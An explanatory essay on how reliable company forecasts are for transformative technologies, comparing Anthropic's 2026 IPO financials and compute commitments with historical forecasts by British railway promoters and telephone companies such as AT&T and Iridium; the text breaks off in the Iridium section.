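# How reliable are company forecasts of returns from transformative technologies?

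## What do companies forecast, and how can reliability be measured?

A company forecast is a company's stated expectation of a future quantity, such as how many customers it will have in three years or how much they will pay. Forecasts matter most in businesses that build large networks, because a railway company must lay track, and a telephone company must put up masts, before the first customer buys anything. AI developers are in the same position. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models, and the lead time (the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it) can be years. All these companies must build before demand is certain or they will have nothing to sell, but they risk building for demand that never comes.

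Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a current example. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) compares its obligations with those of its customers. Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and it owed much of that however little its customers used. The customers mostly pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic's contracted but undelivered sales came to about $10.8 billion. A week after the filing, the company published a fuller total of $895.4 billion for its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).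 That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

Commitments on this scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing, so they depend on forecasts. To judge how far to trust such forecasts, an outsider has to check how earlier ones turned out, which requires establishing exactly what the company forecast and deciding how to score it.

### Adoption, revenue, profit and return

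People use "returns" for at least four quantities. Adoption is the number of customers, or how much they use the technology. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is revenue less costs, and return on capital is profit relative to the money investors put in.

A company can forecast its customer numbers and revenue perfectly while its investors lose money. Suppose it spends $1,000 million on a network that will last ten years, and a million customers pay $300 a year each, as it expected. If running costs are higher than planned and exceed $200 million a year, the network will not earn back what it cost to build.

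| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 million | 1 million |
| Revenue per year | $300m | $300m |
| Running costs per year | $180m | $220m |
| Surplus per year | $120m | $80m |
| Surplus over ten years | $1,200m | $800m |
| Cost of the network | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Gain or loss to investors | +$200m | −$200m |

Running costs were 22% above the forecast, which was enough to turn the gain into a loss of the same size. Profit is a small difference between large revenues and large costs, so a modest error in either can exceed it.

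Something similar happened at Anthropic between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue rose by 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, so an analyst could have forecast the third quarter's revenue correctly and still expected a profit. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost far more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges from a programme that matches donations.

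A forecast that a company will "reach profitability" by some year is hard to score unless it names the measure of profit. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes (debts that can turn into shares) and similar instruments, and used no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months. There is a good case for ignoring the revaluation, but cash flow also leaves out the $2.2 billion of pay that staff received in shares, which is a real cost to the other owners.

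### Who reads the forecast

The same company may produce several numbers for the same year, written for different readers. The author's incentives differ too.

| Kind | Main readers | Gain from a high number | Gain from a low number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal plan | Managers and the board | A larger budget | A plan that is easy to beat |
| Target | Staff, sometimes investors | More effort | Safer bonuses |
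| Investor presentation | Private investors and lenders | More money at a higher valuation | Credibility in the next funding round |
| Public guidance | Shareholders and analysts of a listed company | A higher share price now | A pleasant surprise when results come out |
| Prospectus statement | Buyers in a public share sale | A higher price for the shares | Protection against lawsuits |

A target is not really a forecast, because a sales director can set one that she privately expects her team to miss and it may still be useful. The internal plan, which outsiders rarely see, is probably the closest to what a company expects, though a department that wants more money will push its projections up and a manager whose bonus depends on beating the plan will push them down.

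Investor presentations reach the public more often. In mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic had told investors that its annualised sales would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. It had just raised $65 billion and was preparing to list its shares, so it had good reason to look strong. The prospectus that followed in October was far more guarded: "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." The two statements are compatible, but they had different readers and carried different legal risks. American law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a prospectus. Congress gave listed companies some protection when an honest forecast proves wrong, but this does not cover initial public offerings. Companies going public tend to describe risks at length and give few numerical forecasts.

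None of this means an official has checked the figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

### Recognised revenue and run rate

Revenue comes in two common versions, and for a fast-growing company they can differ by a factor of two.

Recognised revenue is the sales that a company books in a period under accounting rules. The core principle of the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (2014) is that a company books revenue as it transfers goods or services to the customer, in the amount it expects to be entitled to. American companies follow a closely related standard. A customer who pays $1,200 in advance for a year's subscription therefore adds $100 a month to revenue, rather than $1,200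 when the cash arrives.

Run rate, also called annualised revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. No accounting standard defines it, so each company chooses its own formula. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), a running set of forecasts that draws on the prospectus.

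A company that sells $10 million in January and grows by 10% every month sells $28.5 million in December. Its recognised revenue for the year, the sum of its monthly sales, is $214 million. Its run rate in December, that month's sales multiplied by twelve, is $342 million. Both figures are correct. By Anthropic's own figures, its gap was proportionally wider, with $4.585 billion of recognised revenue in 2025 and a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of that year. Steady growth of between 15% and 16% a month would produce a gap of that size.

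Checking a forecast of year-end run rate against the year's recognised revenue would therefore make a perfect forecast look off by half. The two measures get closer as growth slows. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and its recognised revenue for the third quarter, multiplied by four, was $68 billion.

A run rate describes recent sales, and it becomes a forecast only when someone assumes those sales will continue. That assumption is weaker for usage fees than for annual contracts. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* also cautions that a run rate can make a company look stronger than it is if it is based on a seasonally strong period.

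### Gross and net booking

Companies also differ in how they record sales made through a partner. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $15. Under gross booking, the AI company records $100 of revenue and a $15 expense. Under net booking, it records $85 of revenue. Profit in dollars is the same either way, but profit as a percentage of revenue differs.

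Anthropic books such sales gross, counting the full price as revenue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, books only its own share of certain partner sales, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Deloitte's *FASB Clarifies the New Revenue Standard's Principal-Versus-Agent Guidance* explains that a company is the principal, and books the full price, if it controls the service before the customer receives it. If it only arranges for somebody else to provide the service, it is an agent and books its fee. Accountants consider who is responsible for delivery, who bears the risk of unsold stock and who sets the price, but no single factor settles the question. The accounting professor Francine McKenna said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that two companies with the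 same business model can reach different conclusions.

Estimates of how much the choice matters for Anthropic differ. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, whereas FutureSearch had allowed for a cut of 20% to 40%. According to the prospectus, cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of first-half revenue, so a 6% to 10% cut implies that the cloud providers keep roughly an eighth to a fifth of each marketplace sale. A 20% to 40% cut would mean that they keep between two-fifths and four-fifths, which is hard to believe of a reseller, so the lower estimate looks much closer.

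### Forecast ratio, bias and calibration

When the forecast and the outcome refer to the same quantity, the simplest score is the forecast ratio, which is the outcome divided by the forecast. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. Anthropic told investors that its sales would exceed $50 billion, and its run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Because $50 billion was a minimum, the company may have expected a higher figure, which would make its error smaller.

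Ratios work better than differences in dollars, partly because a large company's errors would otherwise drown out everybody else's. They do need averaging with care. Imagine two forecasts of $100 million, one followed by an outcome of $200 million and the other by $50 million. The first forecast was twice too low and the second twice too high. In dollars the first error looks twice as bad as the second. The plain average of the two ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which suggests a habit of forecasting too low. Logarithms remove the distortion: the natural logarithm of 2 is +0.69 and that of 0.5 is −0.69, so the two errors are equal in size and cancel. For a set of *n* forecasts with ratios *r*, the typical ratio is

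exp[(ln *r*₁ + ln *r*₂ + … + ln *r*ₙ) / *n*]

which in this case is exactly 1.

The method fails for any quantity that can be negative, such as profit. In the network example above, investors expected +$200 million and got −$200 million, which gives a meaningless ratio of −1. Errors in profit have to be expressed in dollars, or as a share of revenue or capital.

Bias is the tendency of a set of forecasts to err in one direction, and a typical ratio well away from 1 suggests it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives many ranges, each with a stated probability of 80%, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them. An unbiased forecaster can still be badly calibrated if the ranges are far too narrow or too wide.

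Measuring calibration requires many forecasts. FutureSearch gave an 80% range of November 18, 2026 to February 15, 2027 for the date on which Anthropic would price its shares. Anthropic priced them on November 18, the first day of the range. That result alone is almost no evidence for or against FutureSearch's calibration. Even ten forecasts provide little evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see six or fewer of ten independent outcomes fall inside 80% ranges about one time in eight. Business outcomes are also seldom independent, since a single boom or slump can raise or lower results across a whole industry. For most companies, calibration can't be measured at all, because they publish a base case and an optimistic case without saying how likely either is.

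Measured reliability also depends on when a forecast was made. Between June and November 2026, FutureSearch's central estimate of Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 rose from $93 billion to $140 billion, fell to $112 billion, then rose again to $128 billion. Forecasters should update on news, but someone who later picks the best or worst of those estimates can make the same record look excellent or poor. A fair comparison therefore sets the lead time in advance, for example by scoring every forecast made one year ahead.

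### Which forecasts survive to be scored

Even careful scoring can mislead if the sample of forecasts is unrepresentative. Spectacular failures get books and business-school cases, while companies whose sales and earnings roughly matched their forecasts get little attention. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects fail badly, and that people remember 90% of the failures but only 10% of the rest. They will remember 18 failures and 8 other projects, and conclude that about 70% of projects fail when the true figure is 20%. Studying only companies that still exist can cause the opposite error, because it leaves out those that failed. Researchers can avoid these errors by choosing a reference class, a set of comparable past cases used to help judge a new forecast, by a rule that does not depend on how the cases ended.

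Much of the record for private AI companies consists of leaks, which raise a related difficulty because each number was selected by the person who passed it on and by a reporter who judged it newsworthy. Newsquawk describes it as normal for companies and their bankers to get strong sales figures into the press before a listing, in order to anchor what investors will pay. An unhappy employee or a rival would choose different numbers. Leaks can be accurate. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews column that gave Anthropic's run-rate formula, citing an unnamed person, and the prospectus later confirmed it. But leaked figures are often published without definitions. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI had a run rate of nearly $70 billion, which turned out to include partner sales booked gross. With a leaked forecast, readers may also not know whether it came from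 the base case or the optimistic one, or whether anyone inside the company was still using it by the time it was published.

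## How well did British railway promoters forecast traffic, costs and profits?

Britain built much of its railway network in three bursts of speculative investment, in the mid-1830s, the mid-1840s and the 1860s. Historians reserve the name Railway Mania for the 1840s boom, the largest relative to the economy. The first two booms make a good reference class because Parliament forced promoters to put their forecasts on record. A company needed an Act of Parliament before it could make landowners sell, and between 1836 and 1845 House of Commons committees had to report on the business plan of each line they recommended. Members worried that a company might dig up an estate and then abandon the line as unprofitable. Forecasts therefore survive for bad railways as well as good ones, although mergers in the 1840s make many outcomes hard to trace.

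### From coach counts to a dividend

Specialists called traffic takers prepared the revenue forecasts. The mathematician Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, traces their method to the hearings on the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832. A typical forecast went like this:

1. Post observers along the existing road for two weeks, day and night, to count the stagecoaches. Allow ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach.
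2. Double the number of passengers, because a railway is faster and cheaper than a coach.
3. Multiply by the length of the average trip and by the fare, usually two old pence a mile (a pound was 240 pence).
4. Add the goods already moving along the road, at the lower railway rates and without any doubling.
5. Subtract working expenses, usually a third of revenue, and divide what remains by the engineer's estimate of the construction cost. The result is the dividend that shareholders can expect.

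The assumption that traffic would double rested mainly on one railway. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester had carried about 450 passengers a day, and the railway that opened in 1830 soon carried as many as 1,200. The secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway reasoned that if traffic had nearly trebled there, it would at least double on his line. Parliament passed his bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent. The allowance for working expenses had even less evidence to support it. John Miller, the engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway, defended a figure of 33% mostly by pointing out that other companies had used it. Engineers also routinely left expenses that insiders knew were unavoidable out of their construction estimates.

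The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway shows how such a forecast could be accurate. In 1838, before the line opened in 1842, its promoters expected 341,421 passengers a year to travel 29 miles each at two pence a mile, which would bring in about £82,500 a year in fares.

| | 1838 forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers per year | 341,421 | 512,216 (first half of 1843, doubled) | 1.50 |
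| Average trip | 29 miles | 23.3 miles | 0.80 |
| Fare per mile | 2d | 1.31d | 0.66 |
| Passenger revenue implied by these figures | £82,500 | £65,100 | 0.79 |
| Passenger revenue, year to June 1845 | £82,600 | £82,300 | 1.00 |
| Goods revenue, year to June 1845 | £41,600 | £35,100 | 0.84 |

The promoters misjudged the number of passengers, the distance they travelled and the fare, but the errors largely offset one another, and two years of growth made up the remaining shortfall in revenue. Odlyzko attributes this to luck, but it was probably also because lower fares attract more passengers. He accepts that far fewer people would have travelled at the forecast fare. Working expenses were 36% of revenue, close to the forecast. But construction cost far more than planned, so shareholders received only a fraction of the dividend they had expected.

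### The boom of the 1830s

The same pattern held more widely. The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 forecasts of six prominent railways with their results in 1843, and Odlyzko adds up Reed's figures.

| Six railways together | 1836 forecast | 1843 outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69m | £11.60m | 2.04 |
| Annual revenue | £1.05m | £0.84m | 0.80 |
| Annual profit | £0.585m | £0.520m | 0.89 |
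| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.44 |

The revenue ratios of the individual lines ranged from 0.60 to 1.06, with a geometric mean of 0.81. Odlyzko judges the traffic takers more favourably, because revenue on these lines probably grew by at least 15% between 1843 and 1845. That would put the forecasts within 5% or 10% of actual revenue, closer than planners of modern rail projects usually get. But he acknowledges that the traffic takers expected a line to reach its full traffic within a year or so of opening. They made no allowance for growth after that, so using 1845 for the comparison makes their forecasts look more accurate than they were. The weak result of the worst performer, the Birmingham and Gloucester, is understandable because it was waiting for a connecting line to Bristol, and its traffic rose by 67% in a year once that line opened.

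Promoters badly underestimated construction costs, but investors still did reasonably well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, follows a shareholder in the London and South Western Railway who expected to pay £50 for one share. By the end of 1843, cost overruns and an extra branch line had raised this to £95.50 for a shareholder who took up every new issue. In late 1844 the investment was paying 9.68% a year, while government bonds paid about 3%. The line's revenue in 1845 was about £350,000, close to the promoters' forecast of £344,285 a year, which they had reached by doubling the £118,499 of existing coach traffic and adding goods and other income.

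Promoters had talked of dividends of 10% to 15%, but few lines paid that much. The financial historian Gareth Campbell, whose figures Odlyzko cites, found that dividends at 52 established railways rose from 4.3% of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847. A more conservative calculation puts the return on shareholders' capital at 4.4% in 1843 and 5.1% in 1844. These returns were decent compared with the 3% on government bonds, but investors had waited years for them. In January 1840, a large group of railways, excluding the three best-placed lines, had a stock market value of only £14.9 million, although shareholders had invested £18.0 million in them. Investors who bought shares then did much better than the original shareholders.

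### The Railway Mania of the 1840s

Parliament authorised 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, when the country had only about 2,500 miles in service. Three of the lines approved in 1845, all in the east of England, merged to form the East Anglian Railway. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, calls it one of the more extreme examples of over-optimism, and it is one of the few railways whose accounts allow a full comparison of forecasts with results.

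| East Anglian Railway | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles | 0.78 |
| Construction cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 | 2.09 |
| Annual revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 (in 1855) | 0.64 |
| Profit as a share of cost | 7.7% | about 2.4% | 0.31 |

The last outcome assumes that working expenses were the planned 37% of revenue. If the share was higher, the return was lower. The revenue figure is from 1855, years after the line opened, so a slow start can't explain the shortfall.

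The national figures are less exact because merged companies kept muddled accounts, but they show forecasting that was nearly as bad. The lines authorised in 1845 were forecast to cost £40.9 million and bring in £4.67 million a year. Odlyzko applies the same proportions to all the lines authorised between 1844 and 1846.

| Great Britain and Ireland | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile, new lines | about £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
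| Annual revenue from the 4,000 new miles open by the end of 1850 | £9.1m | £6m at most |
| Annual revenue of the whole industry | at least £24m, with 8,000 new miles open | about £13m in 1850, with 4,000 open |
| Annual return to shareholders | 7% in the forecasts, 10% in many investors' minds | 1.83% average dividend on ordinary shares in 1850 |

Share prices also collapsed. The best-known railway index fell 64%, from 167.9 in summer 1845 to 60.5 by the end of 1849.

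The 1.83% dividend reported in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) understates how well the railways did as businesses. It went to ordinary shareholders, who were paid only after lenders and the owners of preference shares, which carry a fixed dividend. Lenders and preference shareholders got about 5%. The average return on all the money in the industry, weighted by the capital each group supplied and including the profitable older lines, was about 3%.

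Cost forecasts in the 1840s were no worse than in the 1830s. In both decades, construction commonly cost up to twice the estimate. But promoters had forecast a 10.3% return for Reed's six lines, so those lines could still return 4.5% with costs at double the estimate and revenue a fifth below forecast. Promoters forecast only 7% for the lines of 1845. With revenue at 0.66 of the forecast and costs at 1.5 to 2 times the forecast, that return falls to between 2.3% and 3.1%, roughly the yield on a government bond, which carried none of the risk of building a railway.

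Fraud helped hide the losses, but it doesn't explain them. George Hudson, the most powerful railway chairman of the period, falsified accounts and stole from his shareholders, and his exposure in 1849 gave the public someone to blame. But Odlyzko points out that construction costs stayed high after the crash, when investors were watching closely and professional accountants had begun auditing the books.

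### Why an earlier success misled investors

By 1845 almost everybody believed that railway traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers but not of revenue. Samuel Smiles, a railway secretary, compiled figures for 13 railways, which carried 2.3 times as many passengers in 1846 as their promoters had forecast. He left out revenue, which was close to the forecast because people made shorter trips than expected and paid less per mile. Investors concluded that the traffic forecasts were far too cautious and treated them as a minimum. An 1844 advertisement for the Dundalk and Enniskillen Railway offered a return of 9% if traffic doubled and 12% if it trebled, "which there is no doubt will ultimately be the case".

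Promoters in the 1830s had also started with the best routes. A shareholders' committee investigating what had gone wrong at the York and North Midland Railway later calculated that the company's lines authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65% after interest, compared with 4.15% for those authorised in 1845 and just 0.07% for those authorised in 1846. Some of the difference arose because the newest lines had had the least time to build up traffic, but its size suggests that the company had also run out of good places to build.

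New lines also competed for the same customers. Suppose that coaches carry passengers between two towns, and three companies propose railways that would each cover part of the journey by a different route. Each company's traffic takers count the same coaches, double the number of passengers and assume their own line will carry them all. Parliamentary committees often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for rival proposals, and the usual answer was no. The omission mattered little in the 1830s, when lines were far apart. By the late 1840s, the spa town of Harrogate had three railways. The York and North Midland's branch there cost four times the estimate to build and earned £10,557 a year, compared with the £20,000 its original promoters had forecast.

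The most expensive mistake may have been overestimating how far passengers would travel. Most people assumed that railways existed to connect big cities and that passengers would travel the full length of a line. In *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, Odlyzko (2016) calculates from parliamentary papers that the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average trip of 31.1 miles. In the first half of 1843 the average was 14.4 miles. Few investors had noticed the error in the 1830s because extra passengers made up for the short trips. In the 1840s the error led investors to finance "direct" lines, which ran as straight as possible between large cities and bypassed the towns where most of the customers lived. Robert Peel, the prime minister, and *The Times*, the fiercest critic of the Mania, were both enthusiastic about these lines.

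Finally, investors had heard sceptics predict in the 1830s that railways would ruin their shareholders, and had then seen many of those railways pay good dividends a few years later. John Ramsay McCulloch, the most prominent British economist of the 1840s, had doubted railway profits since 1832, so investors had little reason to listen when he correctly predicted in 1846 that a large share of the new schemes would ruin their backers.

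### What the sceptics could calculate

Most critics of the Mania worried about whether Britain could afford to build the lines so quickly, and hardly asked whether the finished lines would make money. *The Economist* and *The Times* argued that the country could not afford to spend more than about £20 million or £30 million a year on construction.

In October 1846, the popular science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey of the railway industry in the *Edinburgh Review* that included a simple calculation of how much traffic the planned network would need. Existing railways took in about £3,000 per mile each year, which gave their owners a profit of about 5%. Parliament had by then authorised enough lines to make a network of 9,000 miles. For the whole network to earn the same profit, customers would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, compared with total railway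 revenue of about £6 million in 1845. The number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner also showed that the average passenger travelled only 15 miles.

All of this came from published figures and appeared before construction spending peaked in 1847. But Lardner spent only about 200 words of a 25,000-word article on the revenue calculation, and he never told readers that they were about to lose their money. He was also poorly placed to warn them, because ten years earlier he had told a scientific meeting that railways multiplied passenger numbers by four, and promoters had been quoting him ever since.

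In 1846 James Morrison, a wealthy merchant and member of Parliament, suggested that £560 million of railway capital might one day earn £28 million a year, perhaps within "20 or 30 years". His forecast proved very accurate. Investment reached £560 million in 1872, and annual profit reached £28 million in 1875. Investors who hoped for profits on that scale by about 1850 were right about the industry's eventual size but expected it 25 years too early. Track lasts long enough for later owners to profit even after such a delay, but that didn't help investors who needed dividends in 1850.

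Railways made real profits, though these were far too small for the capital invested. Another sceptic, Arthur Smith, wrongly claimed in his pamphlet *The Bubble of the Age* (1848) that railways made no profit at all and were paying dividends out of new investors' money. Robert Lucas Nash, a more careful critic of railway accounts, agreed that directors had misused capital but called the idea that railways earned no profit "preposterous". If Smith had been right, dividends would have ended when new investment more or less stopped in the early 1850s, but on the major lines they only fell.

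### Should investors have known?

Odlyzko regards the Mania as a clear demonstration of market inefficiency, meaning that share prices failed to reflect information anyone could obtain. His main evidence comes from applying the traffic takers' method to the whole country at once, so that no passenger is counted twice. Coaches needed licences, and the licence records imply that they carried passengers about 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that distance and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year. Freight, in the same proportion to passengers as in 1845, adds about £3 million. The method therefore gives total revenue of about £9 million, but the traffic takers' separate forecasts added up to at least £24 million.

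This does show that something was wrong with the forecasts, probably double counting, but investors could not have used it to predict revenue accurately. Railways took £14.4 million in 1851, including £6.9 million from freight, with fewer than 7,000 miles open rather than the 12,000 that Odlyzko had allowed for. That gives a forecast ratio of 1.6 against £9 million and 0.6 against £24 million, so the two figures were wrong by about the same factor. Odlyzko acknowledges the problem and attributes it to economic growth, which the traffic takers' method left out.

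Campbell judges investors less harshly. He finds that they accounted well for short-term changes in dividends when they priced railway shares, but failed to predict longer-term changes. Once he allows for short-term dividend growth, they seem to have valued railways consistently with other companies for almost the entire episode.

An incident from August 1846 fits his account well. George Carr Glyn, chairman of the newly formed London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that in his personal opinion the 10% dividend could not last once the new lines were finished. Some hurried out of the meeting to sell, and within days the shares had fallen about 5%, from about 235 to 223. Investors did respond to the warning, but this drop was small compared with the later fall, which left the shares about 55% below their peak by the end of 1849.

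Both historians think that investors misjudged the long run, but they disagree about whether investors had any excuse. Investors probably had one for misjudging the exact level of revenue in 1851, since hardly anyone at the time expected steady growth and no railway prospectus that Odlyzko has found mentions it. They had less excuse for expecting 10%, because Lardner's calculation, which needed only multiplication, showed that revenue would have to more than quadruple to pay even 5%.

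### Did investors learn from it?

Britain's third railway boom, in the 1860s, added about 5,000 miles to a network of 10,000. By then investors had learned to distrust promoters' dividend forecasts, and according to Odlyzko hardly anybody wanted to buy ordinary railway shares. But they were happy to buy railway bonds and preference shares, which had kept paying about 5% through the collapse of the 1840s with almost no defaults.

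Those securities had been safe because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow, so that ordinary shareholders took the losses first. Construction contractors, lawyers and financiers found ways around the limits and hid the growing debts in confusing accounts. Ordinary shares fell from 62% of railway capital in 1850 to 40% in 1875. The London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866, and railway shares crashed again in 1867 when investors discovered how much trouble many large companies had concealed. Bondholders did not rely on a promoter's dividend forecast, but they still needed the railway to earn enough to pay their interest.

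## Why did telephone companies misjudge mobile phones, satellites and 3G?

Telephone companies could afford far more research than the railway traffic takers, who worked from two weeks of coach counts, but some telephone forecasts were much less accurate. In the early 1980s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had a forecast of mobile phone subscribers that was about 100 times too low. Iridium, a satellite phone company, expected roughly ten times as many customers as it got. The companies that bought European licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks in 2000 were right that people would eventually pay for the internet on their phones, but they expected this to happen years too soon.

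### AT&T and the 900,000 subscribers

In the popular version of the story, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980, and McKinsey forecast that only 900,000 Americans would have mobile phones by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, according to Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be*, which cites the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. That is about 121 times the forecast.

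AT&T almost certainly had a forecast of between 800,000 and 1 million subscribers, and McKinsey may have produced it, but the evidence for McKinsey's role is much weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (1993) attributes a figure of 900,000 to "a consultant's study" but does not name the consultant. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* traces the same figure to a document that AT&T filed with the FCC. The economist Hausman (1997) reports that AT&T predicted about 1 million subscribers in 1999, and an article in The Wall Street Journal reports that a late-1970s study for Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, predicted 800,000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* names McKinsey without giving a source. A newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), cites McKinsey's website but turns the figure into a forecast for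 the whole world.

Others in the industry were nearly as pessimistic. In 1980 Motorola forecast that ten large American markets would have just 207,399 phones in 2000. Four years later Donald Porter, a marketing director at Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than 2 million subscribers nationally, which seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless. *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman, 2000) shows that forecasts then rose quickly.

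| Date of forecast | Forecaster | US subscribers in 2000 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | AT&T, perhaps through a consultant | 0.9m | 121 |
| 1984 | Donald Porter | over 2m | up to 55 |
| About 1985 | AT&T | up to 30m | 3.6 or more |
| 1995 | Analysts | over 100m | 1.1 or less |

AT&T gave its mobile business to the regional Bell companies when the government broke it up in 1984, and nine years later it agreed to buy McCaw Cellular to get back into the market. Gregson reports in *Breaking Ma Bell* that AT&T may have given up the business to strengthen its position in other markets, or may have believed that the government would not let it keep the business, though people often blame the forecast. Michael Altschul, a government lawyer on the case, recalled that when a reporter asked about mobile phones at the press conference on the settlement, AT&T's executives conferred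 with each other before they answered.

Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, saw the forecast of 900,000 in 1981 and decided to buy licences. They then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area, and he used AT&T's data to persuade bankers that they were worth more. In 1989 he paid $350 per resident for a rival's licences. Although the forecast was 100 times too low, it was apparently high enough to justify the early prices.

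The usual explanation for the error is that forecasters imagined 1980 phones at 1980 prices. In 1984 a car phone still cost $2,500 and a portable one $4,000, according to *Mobile phones* (Leinster, 1984). When AT&T (1991) asked Americans about a very small phone that would work almost anywhere, more than half of households were interested. Interest in a survey doesn't mean people would buy the phone, but the result suggests that their answers depended heavily on the product they had in mind.

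Cheaper calls probably accounted for the smaller part of the growth in mobile subscribers. Hausman studied the thirty largest American markets between 1989 and 1993 and estimated that a 10% price cut raised the number of subscribers by about 5%. At that rate, halving the price would add only about 40%. His estimates also imply that the number of subscribers would have grown 3.4-fold over those four years even if prices and incomes had not changed. Smaller handsets, wider coverage and the example of other users could all have contributed, and a forecaster who allowed only for falling prices would have missed this growth.

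### Early sales and the S-curve

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Sales start slowly, speed up as users influence other people, and slow down again once most potential customers have bought. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass described this process with an equation:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *qN*/*M*)(*M* − *N*)

*N* is the number of people who have adopted the product so far and *M* is the eventual size of the market, so *M* − *N* people have yet to adopt it. *p* measures how readily people adopt on their own, for example after seeing an advertisement, and *q* measures the influence of existing users. If *M* is 100 million, *N* is 10 million, *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.401, the product gains customers at a rate of (0.001 + 0.0401) × 90 million, or about 3.7 million a year.

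Multiplying out the equation gives *pM* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − *qN*²/*M*. The last term is tiny while *N* is a small fraction of *M*, so early sales depend almost entirely on *pM* and *q* − *p*. A market of 10 million with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.41 and a market of 100 million with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.401 both have *pM* = 100,000 and *q* − *p* = 0.4. The table compares these two invented markets with American mobile subscriber numbers from RCR Wireless and, for 2008, from *Mobile Misperceptions*.

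| Years since launch | Market of 10m | Market of 100m | Actual US subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12m | 0.12m | |
| 3 | 0.57m | 0.58m | |
| 4 | 0.94m | 0.98m | over 1m |
| 10 | 6.1m | 12.0m | over 13m |
| 15 | 9.3m | 50.8m | over 60m |
| 25 | 10.0m | 98.3m | 263m |

After three years the two markets differ by 2%, less than the ordinary noise in sales figures, although one will end up ten times larger than the other. A forecaster can estimate *M* with some confidence only when annual sales stop rising, which happens in about year 9 in the small market and year 15 in the large one. Even that estimate can prove too low, because Bass's equation treats *M* as fixed. The American figures stayed fairly close to the 100 million curve for 15 years and then went far beyond it, because better and cheaper phones kept enlarging the market.

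Good early sales therefore prove little. The first American network opened in Chicago in October 1983, and its operator expected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year. It had 4,000 to 5,000 orders within a week, according to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*. This promising start could have led to either market in the table.

### Iridium

Three Motorola engineers began designing Iridium in 1987 as a phone network that would work anywhere on earth, with satellites in low orbit instead of masts. For its market research, the company screened 200,000 people, interviewed 25,000 in 42 countries and approached 3,000 corporations. It concluded that business travellers would pay well to call home from abroad. In 1991 Iridium expected 1.4 million subscribers in 1996, its planned first year, and calculated that it could make a profit with 700,000.

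Iridium began service in November 1998. Its finance chief, Roy Strong, announced that it would have 600,000 subscribers by the end of 1999, enough to break even and start paying down its debt.

| | Forecast or promise | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
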